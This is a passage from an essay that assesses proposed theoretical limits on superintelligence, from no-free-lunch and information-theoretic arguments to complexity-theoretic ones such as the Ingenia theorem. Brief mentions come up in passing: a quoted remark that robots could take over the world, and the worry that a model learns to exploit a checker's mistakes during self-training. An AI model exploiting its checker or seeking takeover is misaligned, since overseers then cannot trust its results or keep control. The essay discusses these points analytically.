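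Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AI that demand success at every computable task. They also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. Both arguments work against unlimited intelligence, but neither applies to the finite range of work that people do, where learning one task can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks can help each other, though they can also compete for a network's capacity. They doubt that one AI could predict how proteins fold and also fold laundry as well as two specialists could, unless it had specialized parts, but an AI with such parts can still be a single system.

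Although the paper criticizes the idea of general intelligence, it proposes an ambitious goal of its own, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. Its main measure would be how quickly it learns. LeCun and his coauthors think this goal may be achievable. If such a system learned nearly all human cognitive work, it would be a superintelligence.

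Majumdar (2026) similarly argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that generality exists only relative to a particular distribution of tasks, and that even humans fail any formal test of it. In his view, claims about artificial general intelligence that name no distribution are undefined rather than false. Naming one is difficult because people differ in their abilities, education and tools. Still, one could choose a large set of tasks that people do for a living and compare a machine with the best human at each, and Majumdar's results don't rule out the machine winning.

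### Would the argument rule out humans too?

If the theorems prevented a machine from being much better than people at a wide range of tasks, they would also prevent people from being much better than lizards. Suppose a chemist has to predict which of 20 untested mixtures will explode. There are 2^20 possible answers, about a million, and averaged over all of them the chemist gets ten predictions right, the same as flipping a coin. In an actual laboratory, only one of those answers is true, and a chemist who uses knowledge of chemistry to predict it might get 18 right. The theorem is correct about the average, but it doesn't limit the chemist's advantage over a coin in the laboratory, so it can't rule out a machine having a similar advantage over the chemist.

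LeCun and Majumdar would not object to the comparison, since they already deny that humans are general. But people developed chemistry and built airliners without being general in that sense, so an AI could surpass them without being general either. The theorems therefore fail the fourth exclusion condition as a law against superintelligence. They are proven and apply to every design, but they only forbid outperforming other methods across all possible problems, which only an unlimited intelligence would need to do.

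Hoel's broader principle would still hold despite this reply if human minds were already at a limit where any gain in one ability required a loss in another. In that case, people who are unusually good at one kind of mental task should tend to be worse at others. For more than a century, psychologists have instead found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single IQ score is informative. Hoel himself writes that IQ predicts the things people associate with intelligence.

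This evidence isn't decisive, because differences in health or schooling could raise or lower all of a person's abilities together and so hide a trade-off that constrains the best minds. But such a trade-off would probably depend on the brain's size and its 20-watt energy supply, and computers have neither limit.

### Every learner needs an inductive bias

The theorems do establish that a learner can't start from nothing. It needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some predictions over others that fit the same data. In the example with 19 numbers, people who guess that 0 goes to 0 are assuming that the rule is f(x) = x. The rule

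f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits the three observations just as well, if one divides each result by 19 and keeps only the remainder. It sends 0 to 9.

Statisticians usually advise choosing from a small family of rules, since a large family will contain something that fits any data by accident. In this example, f(x) = x belongs to the family ax + b and its rival belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each family has only 361 rules, so this advice doesn't favor either rule. The second family looks contrived, but the observations alone give no reason to prefer the first.

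A learner can't get its first bias from experience either. Finding out which problems to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a model of evolution in which a vast population of creatures starts out with every possible function on the 19 numbers equally common. Each day the creatures are given one number, and only those that return the same number survive. After three days, every survivor has answered 4, 8 and 11 correctly. On the fourth day, when the number is a new one, only one in 19 survives, as on the first day, because answering the earlier numbers correctly doesn't make a creature more likely to answer a new one correctly.

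William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, has used the theorems to argue that evolution needs information from outside. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that evolution didn't start with all functions equally common. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so simple functions were more common from the beginning, and this bias suited a world with many simple regularities. AI systems get their first bias from the design of their networks and training methods. Researchers have been building in less and less specific knowledge, and the results have improved.

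### Sequences that defeat any program

A good inductive bias still doesn't make a learner universal. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short proof that every computer program that predicts sequences of bits has a sequence it always gets wrong. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what the program predicts after seeing the bits before it.

Suppose a program first predicts 0 and after that always predicts a repeat of the last bit. It gets every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong, even though the pattern is easy to predict. Adding a rule to detect alternation fixes this, but the improved program will get every bit of some other sequence wrong. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help either, because a sequence can always continue with whichever bit the program rates less likely.

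Legg went on to show that a powerful predictor can't be simple. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose that a predictor p eventually learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p takes only slightly more code to generate than p itself, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a fixed constant. Since p can't predict this sequence, its complexity must be greater than n. Therefore

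K(p) > n − c

A short predictor can be enough for particular sequences. One that always predicts 0 is always right once a sequence becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. But a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can do this, given unlimited time and data. His construction hard-codes the exact number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. No program can calculate that number for every n, so although a suitable predictor exists for any n, there is no general method for finding it.

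Legg's first result also qualifies Hassabis's reply to LeCun. A Turing machine can run any program, and for each computable sequence, some program predicts it. But no single program can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis was therefore wrong if he meant that one learner could learn anything computable. His claim holds only if the program can differ from task to task.

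These results do not distinguish machines from people. If the brain is a computable predictor, there is also a sequence it cannot learn to predict. The lower bound on a predictor's length means that more capable predictors must be longer, but it does not limit how capable they can become, because engineers can write longer programs and train larger networks. Legg's theorem is, however, evidence against a short, elegant formula for intelligence that could run on a computer.

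### Universal induction

A predictor that no computer can run does achieve something close to universality. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed combining the predictions of all possible programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of w = 2^−ℓ. The combined probability M(x) for any sequence x is then at least w times the probability that this program gave it. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on how much worse the combination can do:

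loss of M − loss of the program ≤ log₂(1/w) = ℓ bits

If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, Solomonoff's method loses at most 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Legg's trick doesn't work against this method because the trick requires running the predictor, and nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Running it would require knowing which programs will never produce another bit.

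*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) presents two well-known problems with treating Solomonoff prediction as the ideal way to learn. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, so different languages lead to different predictions. Second, computers can approximate the method, but different approximations do not always converge on the same answer.

Ebtekar and colleagues replied to the first problem in September 2026. They measure the length of a program from the learner's "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner can already look up. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody with an internet connection can get it with a short download command. A learner with access to other programming languages can use those as well, so the choice of the first language matters much less.

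For a learner in that position, Solomonoff's method can do worse than a rival by at most about the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacks. A program with next year's stock prices written into it would easily outperform the method, but nobody can write that program today. With unlimited computing time, the bound guarantees that no realistic alternative would be much more accurate, though the method's predictions could still be inaccurate.

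Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that real AI systems work roughly like this, though the question is still open. One team trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs, without any real-world data, and the networks learned to approximate Solomonoff induction. Other researchers proved that a disproportionate share of the possible settings of a wide neural network compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. This resembles a preference for short programs but isn't the same thing. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the preference extends to all short programs, and what it means for practical training methods.

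Their result also helps explain why specialists often beat generalists. A specialized chess program contains information about chess that a general learner would have to acquire, and it saves computing time. If the general learner has the same information, the specialist mostly loses its advantage in knowledge. It can still save computing time, because the bound doesn't account for how long a computation takes, and learning from less data can require more computing.

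## Whether a learning system can gain information it was not given

Every learner needs an inductive bias and data, and both have to come from somewhere. This suggests another possible law against superintelligence, that people can't get more knowledge out of a machine than they put in. If so, an AI trained on human writing could never know much more than the people who wrote it. Information theory has a theorem that sounds much like this.

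### The data-processing inequality

The theorem is about mutual information, I(X;Y), the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If someone computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

According to the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. Suppose a witness to a fair coin toss reports the result correctly 90 percent of the time. The toss has one bit of entropy, and the report provides about 0.53 bits of information about it. If a messenger relays the report and also gets it wrong 10 percent of the time, the message is right 82 percent of the time and provides only 0.32 bits. A perfect messenger would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no analysis of the report, however clever, could provide more.

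The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that Y and Z together provide about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". The second term is zero, because Z adds no information about X for someone who already knows Y. The last term can't be negative, so for any computer or brain, I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

### Training on a model's own output

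The computer scientist Hector Zenil uses the inequality to argue that large language models (LLMs) can't improve themselves without end. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, describes a series of models, each of which learns from a mixture of real data and the previous model's output. If P is the distribution of real data, Q_t is the distribution of the current model's output, and α_t is the share of fresh real data, the next model learns from

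α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Zenil argues that two things go wrong as α_t, the share of real data in training, shrinks to zero. First, rare things disappear. If a model uses some expression once in every 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of leaving it out, and a successor that copies the sample exactly will never use it. Second, errors accumulate. Each round of training shifts the model's averages slightly at random, and with no real data to correct them, the typical error after a hundred rounds is ten times as large as after one. If each round includes 10 percent real data, the typical error levels off at about 2.3 times the error after one round.

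Researchers call this deterioration model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as one of several practical obstacles, along with flawed benchmarks and the computing power each round uses. Zenil makes a stronger claim. If each model learns only from the one before, the data-processing inequality implies that no model can have more information about the real world than its predecessor, and he concludes that the models can't become more intelligent either.

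Zenil's proof covers only part of what self-improvement could mean. He describes self-improvement as an AI improving its own architecture or training process. An AI that invented a better training method and applied it to the original human data would not be learning from its own output. The inequality would still limit it to the information in that data, but the earlier model may have extracted only a fraction of that information.

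Developers can also select which outputs to train on. If a model gets 10 percent of problems right, and a checker accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, about 68 percent of the accepted answers are correct. A model that learned to imitate them would do far better. Zenil accepts that self-improvement can work with a perfect checker, such as the rules of a game, but objects that open-ended work has none. The example shows that an imperfect checker can still help. However, if the checker accepts the same wrong answers every time, more rounds of training won't remove them, and Zenil is right to worry that a model will learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

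### Dembski and Marks's conservation of information

In the 1950s the physicist Léon Brillouin wrote that a computing machine creates no new information but transforms known information in a valuable way. *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), by the intelligent-design advocate William Dembski and the Baylor University engineer Robert Marks, builds on this remark and on the no-free-lunch theorems, which Dembski also uses to argue against evolution. They quote Schaffer, who wrote that a learner that beats chance without any information about its problem would be like a perpetual-motion machine.

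Dembski and Marks measure how much help a search receives. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted one with probability q, the "active information" is

log₂(q/p)

Help that raises the chance of success from 2^-20 (about one in a million) to 1/2 therefore counts as 19 bits. Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight tries have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. For someone who knows that all five digits are even, eight tries have an 8 in 3,125 chance, which is 32 times as high, so this knowledge counts as 5 bits.

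This measure is flawed because it also counts work as information. Trying more combinations raises the chance of success, and Dembski and Marks include that increase in active information. If only one of 2^20 options is right, testing half of them instead of one raises the chance of success from 2^-20 to 1/2. This also counts as 19 bits, although nobody has revealed anything about where the answer lies. The searcher only needs to recognize the right option and make 524,288 tries, which is easy for a computer.

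Dembski and Marks then ask, in *The Search for a Search*, where the help comes from, since someone must first find a good search method. If the average success rate of all methods is p, at most a fraction p/q of them can have a success rate of q. In the 19-bit example, that is one method in 524,288. Choosing a method blindly is therefore no easier than searching blindly, and Dembski argues that the help must ultimately come from an intelligent designer.

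In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2005) explains that there are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and only a minuscule fraction of them would produce a complex animal. He agrees with Dembski that a blind search would never find one, but rejects Dembski's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem that natural selection could do no better without help.

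But the theorem averages equally over every way of assigning fitness to genomes. Häggström points out that this amounts to drawing each genome's fitness separately at random, so knowing the fitness of one genome would not help predict the fitness of another. Changing one letter of an animal's DNA would then be as drastic as replacing its whole genome with random letters. In reality, most people are healthy despite being born with dozens of new mutations. Similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, and natural selection can exploit this without being given any information about which genomes are fit.

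After Dembski and Marks responded to Häggström, he answered that the uniform distribution is a model assumption, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007). In their 2009 paper, Dembski and Marks defend the uniform distribution with an eighteenth-century principle that people should treat all possibilities as equally probable when they have no prior knowledge. The principle doesn't make the fitness of real genomes random, though it may be reasonable advice for someone who knows nothing about them.

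Dembski still defends his law. In *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, he discusses it as the principle that a search redistributes information from existing sources. This version would hardly restrict AI, because regularities in nature can be such a source, and machines can learn from them as people do.

### Dembski's case against general AI

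Dembski has also written an essay against artificial general intelligence, *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. He concedes that AI violates no physical law, unlike faster-than-light travel and some other ideas from science fiction. He argues instead that AI has an "oracle problem". In computer science, an oracle is an outside source of answers that a program can consult. Dembski thinks language models depend on people as their oracles and would degenerate without a continual supply of new human information. He cites research on model collapse as evidence.

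He also argues mathematically that a neural network can only blend what is already there, because it represents everything as a point in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. He thinks real creativity requires a new dimension. But a digital camera can photograph something nobody has seen before, even though every photograph it takes is also a point in one finite-dimensional space, with a few numbers for each pixel.

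Dembski recognizes that people might face the same oracle problem. He answers that the universe may be open to information from "transcendent sources", which people receive somewhat as a radio receives a broadcast. Without this premise, his argument would count against human creativity too. Anyone who thinks a machine could match the human mind is unlikely to accept the premise, so the argument fails the first exclusion condition, which requires support independent of the dispute.

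### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind developed to play chess, shogi and Go, is a good test of the claim that machines can't produce more knowledge than people put in. It started with only the rules of each game and no examples of human play. It then played millions of games against itself, with training that rewarded winning and penalized losing, and became much better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules and the training method are simple to describe, yet the finished network takes up megabytes.

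AlphaZero became more knowledgeable than its teachers, so a law that forbade this would fail the exclusion conditions, because something known already does what it forbids. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that doesn't forbid this, and AlphaZero doesn't violate it. The rules of chess completely determine which moves are best in every position. Once the rules are known, the best moves contain zero additional bits of Shannon information, so AlphaZero didn't need to gain any.

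Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for the work of computing. The clues of a properly made sudoku determine the whole solution, so by this measure someone who has read the clues has no uncertainty left. But that person still has to solve the puzzle, and afterward knows something useful that they didn't know before. Mathematicians also gain knowledge this way when they derive theorems from axioms.

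Zenil's proposed remedy for model collapse depends on the same kind of gain. He wants to combine language models with programs that manipulate symbols, and claims that this escapes the data-processing inequality, but the inequality applies to every computation. He is right that running a Python script can produce an answer that a model would get wrong by predicting the output. This shows only that computing can be useful without adding Shannon information.

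Dembski accepts that AlphaZero improved without continuing human help. He says this was possible because a computer can represent a game exactly and tell good play from bad. This is a fair reason to doubt that self-play would work as well for law or politics, where results are harder to check. But the objection applies to one training method and doesn't establish a general law about information.

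### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes computing time into account. They consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, they call the first term the epiplexity of the data, short for epistemic complexity, and the second its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited time can find, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

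By this measure, a computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from true randomness. If it turns 256 bits into a million, the string still has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy. But for an observer with limited time who doesn't have the seed, the string has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. This assumes that such generators exist, which is widely believed but unproven.

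Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues used a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. They ran three of the rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They estimated epiplexity from how much the models' prediction error fell during training and how long that took.

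| Rule | What the models learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Predicted the result almost perfectly after little training | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept improving slowly with more training | High | Medium |

The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produced much for the models to learn. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on records of chess games. Some models saw the moves before the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. Both orders contain the same total Shannon information. With enough computing power, the second order was harder to predict but had more epiplexity, probably because the models had to learn more about the board.

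*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, adds that a simulator of financial crises can teach a risk model a lot, but the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall to almost nothing if the learner also receives the simulator's code. Someone who has AlphaZero's code would still need thousands of hours on specialized chips to get the finished player, so its training is still valuable to them.

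Epiplexity doesn't measure how useful the structure is for any particular task. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as data sets get larger, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, which is very slow. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments with trained networks. The researchers still expect the amount a learner can extract from the same data to generally rise with its computing power rather than stay fixed.

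### New data from acting in the world

A model whose training data ends before an election can't deduce the winner with certainty, however long it computes. It needs new data to find out, and an AI able to act can collect some. In the coin example, a second, independent witness who is also right 90 percent of the time raises the total information about the coin from 0.53 bits to 0.74. The data-processing inequality allows this because the second witness observed the coin itself rather than relying on the first report.

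This also weakens Zenil's case for letting the share of fresh data shrink to zero. He argues that a self-improving AI would eventually have to rely mainly on its own outputs rather than a permanent outside source. But an AI can become independent of people without losing contact with the world. If it designs a chemical experiment and a robot carries it out, the result is fresh data, even with no human involved. Zenil concludes that AI needs continuous contact with the real world, as human scientists do. That need could slow progress wherever experiments take a long time, but it doesn't make progress impossible.

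### Levin's conservation inequality

In 1974 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a conservation law for information that doesn't depend on probabilities. Like Legg's theorem, it uses K(x), the length of the shortest program for a string x. The information that two strings have about each other is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This is the number of bits saved by describing the two strings together. Levin's inequality states that for any program A,

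I(A(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that processing one string with a program can't increase its information about another string by more than a constant. The constant depends on the program but not on the strings, and allows for information that the program itself contains. The law also covers programs that use random numbers. These can gain m bits only by luck, with a probability of at most about 2^-m. Levin stated the law without proofs. Vereshchagin's *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) gives what he describes as the first published proof of the version for random processes.

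This law doesn't count against AlphaZero either. Perfect chess play has a short description, because a short program could find it by working through every possible game. The rules of chess therefore already contain nearly all the information about it. Like Shannon's measure, Levin's doesn't account for how long a computation takes.

The law does forbid gaining information about uncomputable facts by computing. The standard example is whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, which no program can determine in every case. *Enumerable Distributions, Randomness, Dependence* (2012) applies the inequality to the infinite sequence that records the answer for every program. For programs up to n bits long, knowing how many eventually stop would be enough to work out which ones do. Someone who knew that number could run all the programs side by side, wait until that many had stopped,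 and conclude that the rest never would.

Writing this number down takes only about n bits, but Levin's inequality implies that a program can't produce many more bits of this information than it already contains, however long it runs. *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms* (2013) extends the result to an imaginary process more powerful than any ordinary program. This process can keep revising its answer as long as it eventually settles on one, even if no one knows when it has. It can increase one string's information about another only to the extent that the two strings already contain information about which programs stop.

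Levin's inequality therefore rules out a machine that becomes all-knowing just by thinking. A superintelligent chemist or engineer would only have to work out more of the computable consequences of what it knows than people do, which doesn't require knowing which programs run forever. How many consequences it could work out would depend on how long the computations take.

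## Problems too hard for any computer to solve in time

A computer may be able to answer a question in principle and still need longer than the age of the universe to do it. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many useful problems, the work seems to grow so fast that better hardware makes little difference. If thinking better than people required solving such problems, complexity theory might rule out superintelligence. In 2024, researchers announced a proof of a similar claim.

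### Polynomial and exponential growth

In the traveling-salesman problem, someone has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. Five cities allow only 12 different tours, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion tours per second would take almost two years to check every tour of 20 cities and about ten million years for 25.

A method from 1962 is faster than checking every tour. It takes roughly n²2^n steps for n cities, which is about 4 × 10^8 steps for 20 cities but about 10^34 for 100. The number rises so quickly because the factor 2^n doubles with each added city, which is exponential growth. In polynomial growth, the number of steps rises as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n^5. Mygdalas (2026), in *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity*, compares a method that takes n^5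 steps with one that takes 2^n, at a millisecond per step. For a problem of size 10, the first takes 100 seconds and the second about one second. For size 50, the first takes about half a week and the second about 35,000 years.

Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps it takes grows polynomially with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. The class NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometers?" is in NP, because anyone given such a tour can add up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

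Another NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether n statements can be labeled true or false in a way that obeys a list of rules, such as "statement 3 is true, or statement 8 is false, or statement 21 is true". A computer can always solve the problem quickly if no rule mentions more than two statements, but with three statements per rule it is NP-complete.

Nearly all experts expect that P and NP are different classes, meaning that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. If P and NP were the same, finding a mathematical proof would be about as easy as checking one, but mathematicians find it harder.

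### Aaronson's principle of physics

Scott Aaronson proposed in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that physicists might come to treat the hardness of these problems as a law of nature. He calls this the NP Hardness Assumption and compares it to the bans on perpetual motion and faster-than-light signals. He suggests that such a principle should have good evidence behind it and place interesting constraints on new physical theories.

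For evidence, Aaronson examined devices that people had proposed for solving NP-complete problems. According to folklore, soap films can find the shortest network of lines connecting a set of points, a problem related to the traveling-salesman problem. To test this, he put copper rods between two glass plates as pegs and dipped them in soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually found the shortest network. With more pegs it often didn't, and dipping the same arrangement twice could produce different networks. A soap film stops changing once no small change would shorten it, even if a shorter network exists, just as a rock can rest in a mountain crevice when there is lower ground beyond the ridge.

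More sophisticated schemes fail too. A quantum computer can represent all 2^n possible answers at once, but a measurement reveals only one of them, and any quantum method that ignores the structure of the problem needs about 2^(n/2) steps. Someone travelling at nearly the speed of light could return from a short trip to a computer that had run on Earth for billions of years, but reaching that speed would take far too much energy. Aaronson thinks such failures strengthen the principle, as the failure of Maxwell's demon strengthened the second law of thermodynamics.

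The assumption also meets his second test. It implies, for instance, that nobody can send information into their own past or store a number with unlimited precision, because either ability would make NP-complete problems easy. In 2026 Mygdalas restated the assumption as the Physical Extended Church–Turing Thesis, which he credits to Michael Freedman and three colleagues in the early 2000s, and used it to argue that gravity must be quantum. In the rival theory he considers, gravity is a non-quantum field that responds to the average position of quantum matter. An existing quantum method can encode an NP problem in a single quantum bit, so that one solution among 2^100 candidates changes the bit's state very slightly. No known method in ordinary quantum mechanics can detect so small a change quickly, but under the rival theory a computer could magnify it. Mygdalas treats this as evidence against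 the theory, though his argument depends on the assumption being true.

Critics often object that statements about growth imply nothing about any particular problem. For example, a method that takes 1.000000001^n steps is exponential, yet it takes barely more than one step when n = 10^8. Aaronson therefore gives a concrete version of the principle. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a clique is a group of points that are all connected to one another. He claims that no physical procedure can decide in general whether a graph with 10^8 points contains a clique of 10^7 points, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right, within 10^80 seconds (the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old).

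It may seem odd for a law of physics to state only that something would take a very long time. Aaronson replies that the second law of thermodynamics is like this. The molecules in a box will eventually gather on one side by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with their number. He admits one important difference. The second law follows from elementary statistics, while the NP Hardness Assumption rests on unproved conjectures, and a mathematician could overturn it by proving that P = NP. (Even then, a method that took n^10000 steps would leave the concrete version intact.)

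Aaronson complains that people underestimate what solving NP-complete problems quickly would make possible. He has heard people describe the benefit as better airline scheduling. The logician Kurt Gödel saw in 1956 that it would let machines replace mathematicians at settling yes-or-no questions, since a computer could quickly find any proof of reasonable length. A computer could also find the smallest circuit that reproduces a table of stock prices or the works of Shakespeare. A very small circuit would have to exploit patterns in the data, so studying it might allow people to predict the market or generate another play. Aaronson writes that this ability would make us "almost like gods" if knowing something meant having its shortest efficient description.

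The NP Hardness Assumption would therefore rule out one kind of unlimited intelligence in every physical device, but it does not distinguish machines from people. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes Aaronson as saying that if P and NP differ, the limit plausibly applies to brains as well as computers. He adds that robots could take over the world without solving every NP problem, since they would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution. The assumption fails the fourth exclusion condition because it forbids only abilities far above the claimed capability.

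### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) tried to use complexity theory more directly against AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They wanted to refute the claim that current methods will inevitably produce human-level AI soon. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions for training an AI on examples of human behavior. The data contain no errors, and the engineer can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

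They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of up to n bits. For each situation, some set B_s of all the possible behaviors B is human-like. Dr. Ingenia receives pairs of situations and behaviors drawn from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like in every situation, guessing succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

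To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, the task is to decide which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, despite the large difference between them. Pseudorandom strings help explain why, since they look like noise even though a short program generates them.

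Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Give the learner the labeled strings as if they were situations and human behaviors.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

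Each step is fast, so the whole procedure would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If that is impossible, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and will be at best a "decoy". They argue that AI systems seem human-like only because people test them too leniently, and that even better systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if the pieces were easy to build and combine, the whole mind would be easy to build too.

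Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a kind of computation and that a machine could reproduce it in principle, but they claim that nobody could find the right program in a realistic amount of time. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) overstates their result by reporting that it makes human-like cognition in machines "mathematically impossible".

### Guerzhoy's objections

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof concerns the wrong data. The first step of the procedure gives the learner whatever labeled strings the Perfect-vs-Chance problem contains, so the procedure works only with a learner that can handle any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Dr. Ingenia needs a learner for only one distribution, human behavior. If a learner did well on human behavior and failed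 on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, there would be no contradiction.

He illustrates the problem by replacing human behavior with labels on photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Neural networks learned to do this more than a decade ago. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a trivial task.

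A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in a particular case. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of rules about true-or-false statements can all be met at once, is NP-complete, but it is easy when each rule mentions only two statements. Similarly, some data are too hard to learn from, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that this is true of data on human behavior. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people mostly write grammatical sentences, so a learner can rule out a vast number of possibilities in advance.

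Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of "human-like", because a proof can't establish that a distribution is hard to learn without specifying the distribution. It would also have to account for inductive bias, because a learner whose bias suits human behavior might succeed where a blind search would fail. Image classifiers, for example, work so well partly because the design of their networks suits natural images. Guerzhoy doesn't think the existing proof goes wrong on inductive bias, however.

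Another possible way to repair the argument is to point out that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption methods whose output no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do so. If the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data omit something essential, such as a secret key, the task is impossible for a reason that has little to do with human intelligence.

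According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that it matters that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows a great deal of data that no human would produce. His critique appeared in 2026 in the journal that published their theorem, and van Rooij and her coauthors do not appear to have published a detailed answer. They have kept to their wider position. In a notice about a later article, Radboud University quotes them comparing AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

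Guerzhoy's main objection is correct, so the theorem does not count against AI trained on human data. He does not claim to have shown that human behavior is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, presents the theorem as a case where stating an argument formally helped expose its flaws.

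Even a repaired theorem would not rule out superintelligence, because it is about imitating people. A chess program can win with moves no human would think of, even though it would do badly at AI-by-Learning. To rule out superintelligence, the theorem would have to cover programs that learn by pursuing a goal, as AlphaZero did, and those don't need to match human behavior.

### Good answers to hard problems

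*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a looser form of the argument, which holds that AI will do most important tasks only slightly better than people because those tasks are NP-hard. Gwern lists several ways around NP-hardness. A computer can accept a nearly optimal answer or use a method that is slow only in rare cases. It can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes on the floor.

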